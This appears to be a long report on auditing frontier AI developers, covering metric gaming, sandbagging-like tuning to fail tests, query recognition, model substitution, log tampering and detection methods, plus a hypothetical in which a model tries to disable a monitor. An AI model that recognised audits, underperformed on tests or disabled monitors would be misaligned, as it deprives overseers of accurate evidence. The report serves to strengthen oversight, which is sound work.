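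All of this data is synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose settings that would trigger each mechanism rather than fitting them to a real company. They also assigned no payoffs, so the results cannot show which strategy a company would prefer. Their auditor sees the true score whenever it checks, whereas an AI auditor has to estimate it with imperfect tests. The detection times therefore don't predict how long detection would take in an audit of a frontier developer. The arithmetic behind attrition still applies to real audits. If a developer reports a refusal rate from 100 prompts instead of 1,000, an auditor should ask why, and should set a minimum sample size before seeing the results.

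### Gaming a published metric

A developer that knows how an auditor will calculate a score can improve the score without reducing the harm. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied this for social media platforms, which regulators in the UK and the EU increasingly judge by safety metrics. In their model, a detector scores each post for harmfulness, and the platform passes if the average score of the posts it recommends is at most 0.20. Several versions of a post can carry the same meaning, for instance the same hateful sentence with a different verb. If the detector misses one version, the platform can recommend it and pass.

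Their repair groups versions that mean the same thing and gives each the group's highest score, so switching between versions no longer helps. They tested it on 500 randomly generated sets of posts, with a platform that maximised its own benefit while staying within the limit.

| How the auditor scores a post | Average share of recommendations that were harmful | Platform's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
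| By its own score | 100% | 0.887 |
| By the average score in its group | 26.6% | 0.712 |
| By the highest score in its group | 11.6% | 0.684 |

The repair also gives the auditor an upper limit on harm:

share of harmful content ≤ measured score / α + η

To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and uses the lowest of these. The term η allows for posts the auditor has labelled or grouped wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.85 and there are no labelling errors, so a platform that scores 0.20 can show at most about 24% harmful content. If the detector gave every version in some harmful group a score of 0.05 or less, the limit would be at least 400%, which rules out nothing. The auditor can't base η on average labelling accuracy, because the platform could concentrate on the few posts with wrong labels.

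The simulations avoided these difficulties because they had no labelling errors and the detector recognised at least one version of every harmful post. Burnat and Davidson also built an example from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. In this example, the repair reduced harmful content from 47% to 17%, but Burnat and Davidson invented the detector's scores and the platform's benefits, so it did not test a real system.

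For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a model that refuses the phrasings in a published test but answers the same requests when they are worded differently. Suppose an auditor writes 20 harmful requests in five phrasings each, and the model answers only one phrasing of each request. The failure rate across all 100 prompts is 20%. If the auditor instead scores each request by its worst phrasing, the model fails on all 20, which is closer to what a determined user would experience.

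The paper's guarantee covers only versions that the published rules include, which leaves a gap for language models. Users can invent unlimited phrasings, and a developer can train its model to refuse the published ones. An auditor could publish the scoring rule and the types of request but keep the prompts private and write new ones for each audit. The developer could then contest the method but could not prepare for the particular test.

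### Staying close to the approved model

A developer could also make a change so small that the auditor needs a long time to notice it. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, modelled a company that promises to run a certain reference model but may run an altered version that earns it more. An auditor reads the answers one by one and stops the company once the evidence of a change is strong enough. The auditor must keep the risk of a false accusation at or below a chosen level, α, which here has nothing to do with the α in the previous formula. For small α, the expected number of answers before detection is roughly:

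ln(1/α) / evidence per answer

The evidence per answer is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell the altered model's answers from the original's. The company wants the highest total gain before detection, so it maximises its gain per answer divided by the evidence per answer.

Suppose α is 5%, and a change gains the company 1 per answer but reveals 0.1 units of evidence each time. Detection takes about 30 answers, so the company gains 30 in total. A subtler change that gains only 0.7 per answer but reveals 0.05 units goes undetected for about 60 answers and gains 42, so the company prefers it. Harris and colleagues proved that the company's best strategy has the same form as a common training method, which rewards a model for doing a task well and penalises it for moving too far from the original model.

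They tested the idea on a company that charges by the token and trains its model to give longer answers than customers need. The auditor knew the original model and the company's incentive, but not the altered model. It trained its own version of the model such a company would probably build, and tested for that. The table compares this auditor with one that knew the altered model exactly and one that tested for a broad mixture of possible changes. The results are for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The margin is the smallest improvement that makes a change worthwhile for the company.

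| Margin | Answers needed, exact knowledge | Answers needed, auditor's own version | Answers needed, broad mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The auditor's own version raised false alarms in 1% to 6% of the trials with an unaltered model, compared with 9% to 20% for the broad mixture. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the change was so obvious that every test needed only about one answer to detect it.

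These experiments used real language models, but every answer continued the same four-word story opening, and the company's incentive was simple. An auditor of a frontier model would rarely know the incentive so precisely. The auditor would also need the probability that the reference model assigns to each answer. Anyone can calculate this for an open model, but doing so for a closed one requires at least grey-box access. The test checks only whether the company runs the promised model, not whether that model is safe, and it fails if the company gives the auditor a different model from the one customers use. An auditor who can guess what a developer has to gain should design its test around that guess, because a general search for any kind of change was up to three times slower in these experiments.

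### When the assumptions fail

The worked case gives exact gains and losses, but a real auditor can only estimate them. The auditor can allow for errors in its estimates by choosing a probability away from the edges of the range. If it tests A with probability 0.40, a gain in A of just over 4 makes cheating worthwhile. With a probability of 0.56, the plan still deters cheating if the gain is as high as 7.6 in A or 4.7 in B.

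Auditors who use one plan for several developers need more tests per developer than those who plan for each separately. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies audits of many different parties and judges each plan by the worst equilibrium it could lead to. Suppose a second developer gains 2 in area A and 5 in area B. Separate plans need 0.65 perfect tests for the first developer and 0.70 for the second. A shared plan has to deter the larger gain in each area, which takes 0.85 tests per developer.

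Penalties are a bigger problem, because an auditor can usually only report what it finds. If a regulator acts on half of the reports, the expected loss in the worked case falls from 6 to 3, and the auditor needs nearly 50% more testing. If cutting corners were worth $10 million to a developer and its only loss were Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, the auditor would need a 91% chance of detection to deter it. If the total loss were $15 million, a 40% chance would be enough. A delayed launch or lost customers could cost a large developer that much, but only if the findings become public or stop the release. The Illinois law's good-faith exemption also lowers the expected penalty for a developer that can present a deliberate shortcut as a mistake.

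A company doesn't always act as a single rational player either. A manager may get the credit for releasing a model on time, while the company pays any penalty a year later. The manager could then cut corners even though the company stands to lose. Penalties for individuals, or internal rules that make managers answer for the evaluations they approve, would bring managers' incentives closer to the company's.

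Finally, random tests deter only people who know they are breaking the rules. The possibility of an audit will not lead a team to fix an evaluation it doesn't know it has misconfigured. To catch honest mistakes, the auditor should test where errors are most likely and most harmful, which may not be where a developer has most to gain from cheating. An auditor can both catch mistakes and deter cheating by choosing most tests according to risk and the rest at random, as long as the chance of detection in every area stays high enough to make cheating unprofitable.

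## When the developer controls the records

Random selection works only if the auditor draws from a complete list and the records behind each item are true. The developer usually supplies both. In the invented cyber example, the auditor learns from the company's own report and log that the model solved 6 of 40 exercises. Such records can mislead in at least five ways:

- The company leaves a model or a run off the list, such as an internal model that solved 25 exercises.
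- Staff run the exercises under several settings and report only the lowest score.
- Someone alters or deletes log entries, or a software fault loses them.
- Staff write a document for the audit. A risk assessment dated March may date from June, after the release decision it supposedly informed.
- Employees who know about a problem cannot speak freely, because of confidentiality terms, a manager in the room or fear for their jobs.

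### Error, selection and fraud

An error is an unintended mistake, such as a mistyped score. Repeating a random sample of results will find errors if they are common enough.

Selection can mislead an auditor even if every record is true. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of scoring below the danger threshold in any one run. A developer that runs the test five times and reports the lowest score has a 76% chance of reporting one below the threshold. An auditor who repeats the test will probably get a higher score and notice the difference. But if the developer tried five settings and reported only the result from the one with the smallest token budget, a repeat under that setting will match the report, so the auditor has to find out what else the developer ran.

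Fraud means knowingly creating a false record or hiding a true one. If the same person can change both the report and the log, comparing them does little to detect fraud, so the auditor needs a source that person does not control.

The direction of the mistakes can help tell honest errors from deliberate ones. If an auditor finds eight unrelated scoring mistakes, and each was equally likely to raise or lower the score, the chance that all eight favour the developer is 1 in 256. A single faulty grader could also produce eight mistakes in the same direction, so the auditor should look for a common cause before suspecting anyone.

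### Random draws from raw logs

To check for selection, the auditor can take these steps:

1. The developer hands over the full log before it knows which entries the auditor will choose.
2. The auditor draws entries at random.
3. For each entry, the auditor reads the raw transcript and works out the score again.
4. The auditor checks whether that run appears in the developer's report.

Starting from the log is essential because an auditor who starts from the report and looks up each result in the log learns whether the reported runs took place, but will not find runs that the report left out. Financial auditors use "tracing" for checking from the log to the report and "vouching" for checking from the report to the log.

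If a log holds 500 runs and the report omits 25 of them, an auditor who draws 41 runs at random from the log has an 89% chance of selecting at least one omitted run. This assumes that the log is complete and unaltered. The auditor cannot select a run made on a machine outside the logging system, however large the sample.

### Records that someone else holds

The auditor can compare the developer's records with ones the developer cannot easily change, such as a cloud provider's usage data, a red-teaming contractor's invoices, and the utility's electricity readings. If the contractor billed for 300 hours of biology testing and the developer's report describes 120, the auditor can ask what happened in the other 180.

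The auditor has to get these records directly from whoever holds them. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in supposed bank balances probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported at the time that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for three years relied on documents from a trustee and the company instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about the accounts. An AI auditor takes a similar risk by accepting the developer's screenshot of a cloud provider's dashboard.

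Outside records can expose omissions and false entries if whoever keeps them is honest and has no stake in the result. A cloud provider that has invested in the developer is a weaker check. Outside records also usually lack detail. An invoice shows how long the testers worked but not what they found, and the power bill may be the only outside record of work done entirely by the developer's staff on its own machines.

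### Compute accounting

Compute accounting applies the same idea to processors. The auditor determines how many processors the company has, calculates how many processor-hours they could have supplied, and subtracts the hours accounted for by training, research, customer use and idle time. A large remainder could come from an undisclosed training run.

An illustrative company with 100,000 processors has 216 million processor-hours available over 90 days. If its records explain 95% of them, 10.8 million are left. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per processor, the company could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in those hours. That is roughly a sixth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Illinois law starts to apply. A run of 10²⁶ operations could not fit in the unexplained hours, but a smaller, substantial one could.

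Smaller jobs are much harder to find. Retraining an existing model to behave differently might take 5,000 processor-hours, or 0.002% of the total, which is too little to show up in any realistic accounting. The method also misses processors that the company never listed, and it depends on honest labels. A training run recorded as customer use would leave no remainder. The auditor can check a sample of jobs against their labels, or compare the totals with power readings.

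### Tamper-evident logs

A developer can make later changes to a log detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on its contents and on the previous entry's fingerprint. Software calculates the fingerprint with a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, starts from 5. For each run, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the run's score, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

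| Run | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 41 | 6 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 | 6 | 12 | 97 |
| 3 | 9 | 51 | 9 | 82 |

Here someone has lowered the second score from 22 to 12, below the threshold of 20. The third score is unchanged, but its fingerprint is now 82 instead of 51. Deleting the second run would make the last fingerprint 94. In either case, an auditor who wrote down 51 at the time can tell that someone has changed the log.

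In the toy version, a forger could easily find another set of scores that ends in 51. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The chain offers no protection if the developer keeps the only copy, because the developer can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The developer has to deposit the latest fingerprint with the auditor or publish it, and can still rewrite any entries added since it last did so. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described such linked records in 1991, and their company later published fingerprints in *The New York Times*, where nobody could change them unnoticed. Publication also stops a developer from showing different versions of the log to different auditors.

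A hash chain does not reveal an entry that was false when someone wrote it, or an event that nobody logged. If an employee enters 12 when the model scored 22, the chain preserves the 12. False entries and omissions are harder to make when the software that runs the model writes the log automatically.

To test for missing entries, the auditor can start some jobs of its own and check whether they appear in the records. If 20 out of 20 do, the auditor can be 95% confident that the system loses fewer than about 14% of such jobs. This test is useful for detecting faults but provides little evidence about fraud, because an employee who turns off logging for one sensitive run will leave it on for the auditor's jobs.

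### Proof of training and hardware attestation

A stronger check would show that the declared data and training process produced the model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the developer save versions of the model throughout training, along with the data used between them. A verifier then repeats some segments of training between saved versions and checks that each segment leads to the next version.

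Identical training steps can give slightly different results on different processors, so the verifier has to allow some mismatch. Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), showed how a dishonest developer could exploit that allowance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added further checks, one of which uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. The checks caught all the attacks known from the earlier literature.

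Sampling still limits what any such scheme can detect. If a developer hides extra data in 1 of 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50, the verifier has a 5% chance of choosing that segment. The verifier also needs the training data and a lot of computing power. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it followed the declared steps without revealing the data, but published demonstrations have used networks with millions of parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

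Hardware attestation relies on the processor instead. The manufacturer builds in a secret key, which the processor uses to sign a statement about which software is running. Commercial AI processors already offer this. If the manufacturer is honest and the key stays secret, attestation can show that a machine started with the approved program. It does not show whether the program received the data the developer declared, and it covers only the machines on the auditor's list.

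The key is a particular worry in an audit because the developer may have the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and used them to bypass Nvidia's protections. A developer with the skills to build frontier models could probably do the same unless someone guarded or sealed the machines.

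Parts of this technology therefore worked by 2026, but not well enough to settle a dispute about a frontier training run. The two highest assurance levels would use such methods, and Brundage and colleagues asked governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and early pilots.

### What fraud cases show about auditors and tips

Experience with company fraud suggests that auditors should not rely on records alone. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases worldwide. Tips first exposed 43% of them, while external audits first exposed 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

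The 3% is a share of known frauds, so it does not measure what proportion of all frauds auditors catch. The cases came from fraud examiners who chose to answer a survey, and most involved theft by staff. The median loss was $145,000, which would often be too small to matter in an audit of a large company's accounts. Only 5% of the cases involved fraud in financial statements, which external auditors examine. The 3% also excludes any fraud that the prospect of an audit deterred.

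Auditors did better in an older study of large US companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined cases from 1996 to 2004 and credited auditors with revealing about 10% and employees with about 17%. Neither study covers AI, and there have been too few AI audits to calculate a similar rate. But an auditor who examines only documents doesn't hear from employees, who exposed the most fraud in the first study and more than auditors did in the second.

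### Interviews and protected disclosure

Interviews work best when the auditor asks several people separately about the same event, then asks each for a record that would confirm the answer. This can expose procedures that nobody follows or a run that is missing from the log. It depends on the interviewed staff knowing about the problem and feeling able to mention it, and it will miss anything known only to a few people the auditor doesn't interview.

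Whether an auditor finds out about an omitted run can depend heavily on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose that 20 of a company's 200 technical staff know about the run. An auditor who interviews 20 people at random has an 89% chance of reaching at least one of them. If half of those who know are afraid to talk, the chance of reaching someone who will talk falls to 66%. If the company picks the 20 interviewees, the chance could be zero.

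Protected whistleblowing gives employees another way to disclose information, and it can reveal things the auditor never thought to ask about. It depends on employees trusting the protection, and a tip still needs checking because the employee may have misunderstood something or hold a grudge.

The law may not protect someone who reports a danger to an auditor. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not list private auditors among these recipients. A developer can close this gap by promising in a contract not to punish good-faith disclosures to a named auditor and by exempting those disclosures from its confidentiality agreements.

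### Employee evidence in Apollo's agreement

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it less freedom. Apollo can suggest employees for the approved list, UA.News reports, but OpenAI chooses them. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, so it can influence who conducts an interview as well as who is interviewed.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

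Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the team stopped a training run after the model tried to disable a monitor. If Apollo finds the run in the training records, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, readers will learn that it declined and that this weakened a conclusion, but not what the engineer said.

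An attestation also changes the evidence from the engineer's first-hand account to a mere representation. There is a fair reason for the rule, because an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret in passing. But when records are missing and an auditor most needs employee evidence, the rule gives that evidence the least weight.

Apollo's right to describe these limits is the best protection in the agreement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. The protection would be stronger if Apollo published how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, since one refusal in 50 requests means something different from 20 refusals.

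### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

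KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said he was told on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and said the reasons given for the dismissals were a pretext. Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups would now fear being dismissed next.

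OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a note from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said the company remained committed to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

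An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI's note did not specify what the researchers had shared or what the further breach was, and the accounts of the exit conversations come from the researchers themselves. A particular disclosure could break the rules even if contact with METR was part of someone's job.

The dispute affects later audits whichever side is right. An employee who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe has good reason to say very little. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had already made former colleagues afraid. An auditor at OpenAI should therefore treat a lack of employee complaints as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

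Written rules would help both sides. Before interviews begin, the developer could give each employee a signed statement of what they may discuss with the auditor, and name someone to answer questions about borderline cases. If the company later alleges a leak, it can be judged against the statement, and employees who stayed within the rules can show that they did.

### When the developer refuses access

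Financial auditors have settled rules for missing evidence, set out in the international standard ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105. Both separate a claim that the evidence contradicts from a claim that the auditor could not check:

| What the auditor found | Effect is material but confined | Effect is pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
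| Not enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion approves the accounts except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion rejects them, and in a disclaimer the auditor gives no opinion. If a company refuses access, the auditor normally issues a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, because an adverse opinion needs evidence that something is wrong.

Under ISA 705, if a client imposes a limit that could lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor first asks management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Under AS 3105, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly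 restricts their work.

An AI auditor can follow the same steps. When a developer says a record is too sensitive to hand over, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to part of the audit team under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary is a weak substitute if the developer chooses the system and its instructions.

Whether a refusal should also count against the developer depends on how often honest developers refuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and that 12 of those 20 refuse to hand over a certain log. If 16 of the other 80 also refuse, to protect trade secrets, then 12 of the 28 refusals, or 43%, come from developers with a serious problem. If the contract lists narrow grounds for refusal in advance, and the same 12 still refuse but only 4 of the 80 do, the share rises to 12 of 16, or 75%. Agreeing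 on the grounds early therefore makes a later refusal stronger evidence of a problem, though not proof.

These rules already matter for Apollo's pilot. In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo might reach a conclusion about training incentives in that part of the training. It should disclaim a conclusion on whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because "we found no evidence of subversion" would suggest that Apollo had been able to look.

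## When the developer can alter the model under test

Suppose the auditor re-runs all 40 exercises in the invented cyber example, and the model again solves 6. This supports the developer's claim only if customers use the same model, and if the model would do equally badly on cyber tasks outside the test. A developer can undermine these conditions in several ways:

- It can supply a different model from the one in use. The auditor might test a version that solves 6 exercises while customers use one that solves 22.
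- It can tune the model to the test, for example by training it to fail capture-the-flag exercises. The auditor and the customers then use the same model, but its score understates what it can do elsewhere.
- It can recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently. Software in front of the model might look for the auditor's account, or for prompts from a public test, and pass those queries to a weaker model.

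Developers sometimes alter the model under test by accident, through configuration drift or by including public test questions in its training data. A model can also learn to recognise tests without any help from its developer, which requires different remedies.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the established case of query recognition. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test, based on the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

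Repeating the official test would only have produced more clean results. The first evidence came from engineers at West Virginia University, who drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit on the road, although it had passed in the laboratory. The company offered technical explanations for more than a year, then admitted the truth after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. An AI auditor who finds a similar mismatch may have no comparable power to delay a release.

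### Meta's leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version optimised for conversation, which ranked second. The version it released was different, and ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

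Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version" in the small print. A spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test sets. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters.

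Meta's explanation may well be sincere, but anyone who took the score to describe the released model was still misled. The tested model was a substitute for the released one and had been tuned to voters' tastes. Selection may also have contributed, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the release. Outsiders could expose the difference quickly because they could download the released model and compare its answers, which they can't do with a closed model.

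### What passing says about other inputs

The theory of auditing under manipulation deals mainly with models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what happens if a company changes its model after the audit but keeps every answer the auditor has seen, so that repeating the queries would not reveal the change. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays within a chosen error, ε, of the true value for every model the company could switch to in this way.

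A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this requirement. For example, an auditor might check 500 of a group's 1,000 loan applicants at random and find that the lender approved 250. The lender can then approve all or none of the other 500, which moves the group's approval rate to 75% or 25% without changing any audited answer.

The auditor can do better if the company has to use a simple type of model, because each answer then limits what the others can be. Yan and Zhang found the best deterministic strategy, in which the auditor always asks the question whose least helpful answer would leave the fewest questions still to ask. Finding that question takes too much computation in practice, so they also designed a faster, randomised method that needs nearly as few questions.

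This advantage disappears with flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a type of model that can produce any set of answers. They proved that after the audit, the true gap could lie anywhere in a range of width:

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

The gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a range of 2 means that the auditor has learned nothing. Auditing 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, and auditing half of each leaves a range of 1. The formula depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, so no way of choosing them can beat random sampling. Godinot and colleagues proved a similar result for models that can fit any answers on the audited cases and remain accurate elsewhere, as many large models can.

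They also tested 500 configurations of four common types of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, on three datasets. Configurations that could fit random answers more easily left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, the most flexible configurations reached a range of almost 2 with 10% of the data audited. The effect was weaker on the third dataset.

Frontier language models are far more flexible than any of these. But the theorem covers the worst case, where the company can change every unaudited answer without effort. Training a language model to fail one set of exercises while it solves closely related ones takes work, and reworded exercises may reveal it. Passing a black-box test therefore does not guarantee how the model will behave on other inputs, but it can still be useful evidence if the auditor has reason to think such tuning would be difficult.

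For simple models, an auditor can restore the guarantee by asking the company to explain the model's decisions as well as report them. In some of the audits in *XAudit* (2022), only one model ends up fitting everything the auditor has seen, so the company can't switch to a different one without contradicting what it has already told the auditor. Nobody has a comparable method for large language models.

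### Keeping tests private

An auditor can look for manipulation by checking the company's answers on cases whose right answers the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows the auditor's standard. The company can then work out and submit a set of answers that is both fair and plausible by that standard, as long as one exists. The paper therefore recommends that auditors collect their own labelled cases and keep them private.

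Besides privacy, the auditor needs a limit on how far honest answers may differ from its reference answers. Let τ be that limit, and δ the distance from the reference answers to the nearest perfectly fair set. Under the assumptions of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the chance of catching a manipulated set of answers is zero when δ is zero, and approaches 100% as δ approaches τ. If honest answers vary a lot, the auditor has to set a larger τ to avoid false accusations, which makes manipulation easier to hide.

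Private tests also protect against a developer selecting the version of a model that does best on a public test, which needs no special training. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that each give harmful answers to 10% of requests. If it runs a public test of 100 prompts on every version, the lowest rate will average about 5% through luck alone. When the auditor tests the chosen version on new prompts, the expected rate is 10% again.

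Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of selection, along with direct edits to a model's parameters, on four datasets about credit, income and reoffending in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. They could reverse the decision about any individual in their validation data except one by editing parameters, while keeping overall error within 1% of the original. They could still reverse a large fraction of decisions by training many reasonable models and choosing among them. Requiring the models to do well on several measures reduced this effect but did not remove it.

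A private test works only once on the developer's servers, because the developer can record the prompts.

### Hiding which queries count

Developers can use recorded queries during an audit too. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches would then have made scams look rarer than they were.

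A company can hide a small amount of unfairness by giving very few false answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, a company has to change only two answers to pass if the gap between the groups is 0.01 above the permitted level. To catch the company, the auditor can include "canaries", queries whose honest answers it already has, perhaps from the public product. If the auditor includes five canaries and the company recognises them 20% of the time, the auditor has about a 2% chance of noticing the changes.

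They propose that the company answer a much larger set, say 2,000 queries, and fix those answers in advance. The auditor then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which answers are read. By the paper's formula, changing 220 of the 2,000 answers would give the company at least a 95% chance of passing. Five canaries would then expose the changes about 37% of the time.

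The improvement depends on the company wanting to be nearly certain of passing. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could change only 10 answers, and the chance of detection would fall back to about 2%. In calculations on three real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In one dataset, where the smallest group made up 8% of the data, that chance stayed very small even with 50 canaries. The cryptography takes little computing time, and retrieving an entry from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

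Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, instead allow for some false answers. Their auditor can still estimate unfairness if the company corrupts each piece of an answer with a probability below one half, though it needs more queries as the corruption increases. As a rough guide, if a company flips yes-or-no answers independently with probability p, estimating an average takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries, which is 4 times as many at 25% and 100 times at 45%. A company that recognises every query can raise the probability above one half, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

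Auditors can come closest to Volkswagen's road test by querying the public product through ordinary accounts, with requests that resemble normal use. Public test prompts are poor for this because, as Kaur found, they resemble one another much more than they resemble real queries. Querying through ordinary accounts suits tests of safeguards and everyday behaviour, but it is much less useful for measuring dangerous abilities, since that often requires a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Requests for help with a weapon also stand out, however carefully the auditor words them.

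### Comparing the audited and deployed models

The auditor can check whether the model it tested in private is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues include a comparison of the models' statistical signatures in their second assurance level. Most research on these tests concerns resellers of other companies' models, who can profit by secretly serving a cheaper model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that asks a model for random digits or short random strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. IRIS learns these biases from a trusted copy of the model, then looks for them in the suspect model's answers. Within one family of Qwen models, it scored a complete replacement as more suspicious than the genuine model in 99% of comparisons.

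Partial replacement is harder to detect. When a different model answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected the replacement 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. These figures cover only pairs of models that a trial run had shown to be distinguishable. The number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests replaced, so detecting a 3% replacement takes about ten times as many queries as detecting a 30% replacement.

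*API-TAIL* (2026) reports the power to detect when another model answers 10% of requests. With the number of requests fixed at 400, power was at least 70% in 14 of 16 settings and at least 96% in 12 of them. The hardest replacement to detect was the previous release of the same model.

| Where the previous release answered 10% of requests | Detection power, 200 requests | Detection power, 400 requests |
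|---|---|---|
| Outside provider, one set of prompts | 33% | 62% |
| Outside provider, another set of prompts | 69% | 93% |
| Developer's own platform, short responses | 42% | 71% |
| Developer's own platform, long responses | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The last row shows a serious weakness for an audit, because a developer that wants to mislead an auditor is more likely to supply a model closely related to its current one than an unrelated model. With a closely related model, statistical power stayed at or below 7% at every replacement rate tested.

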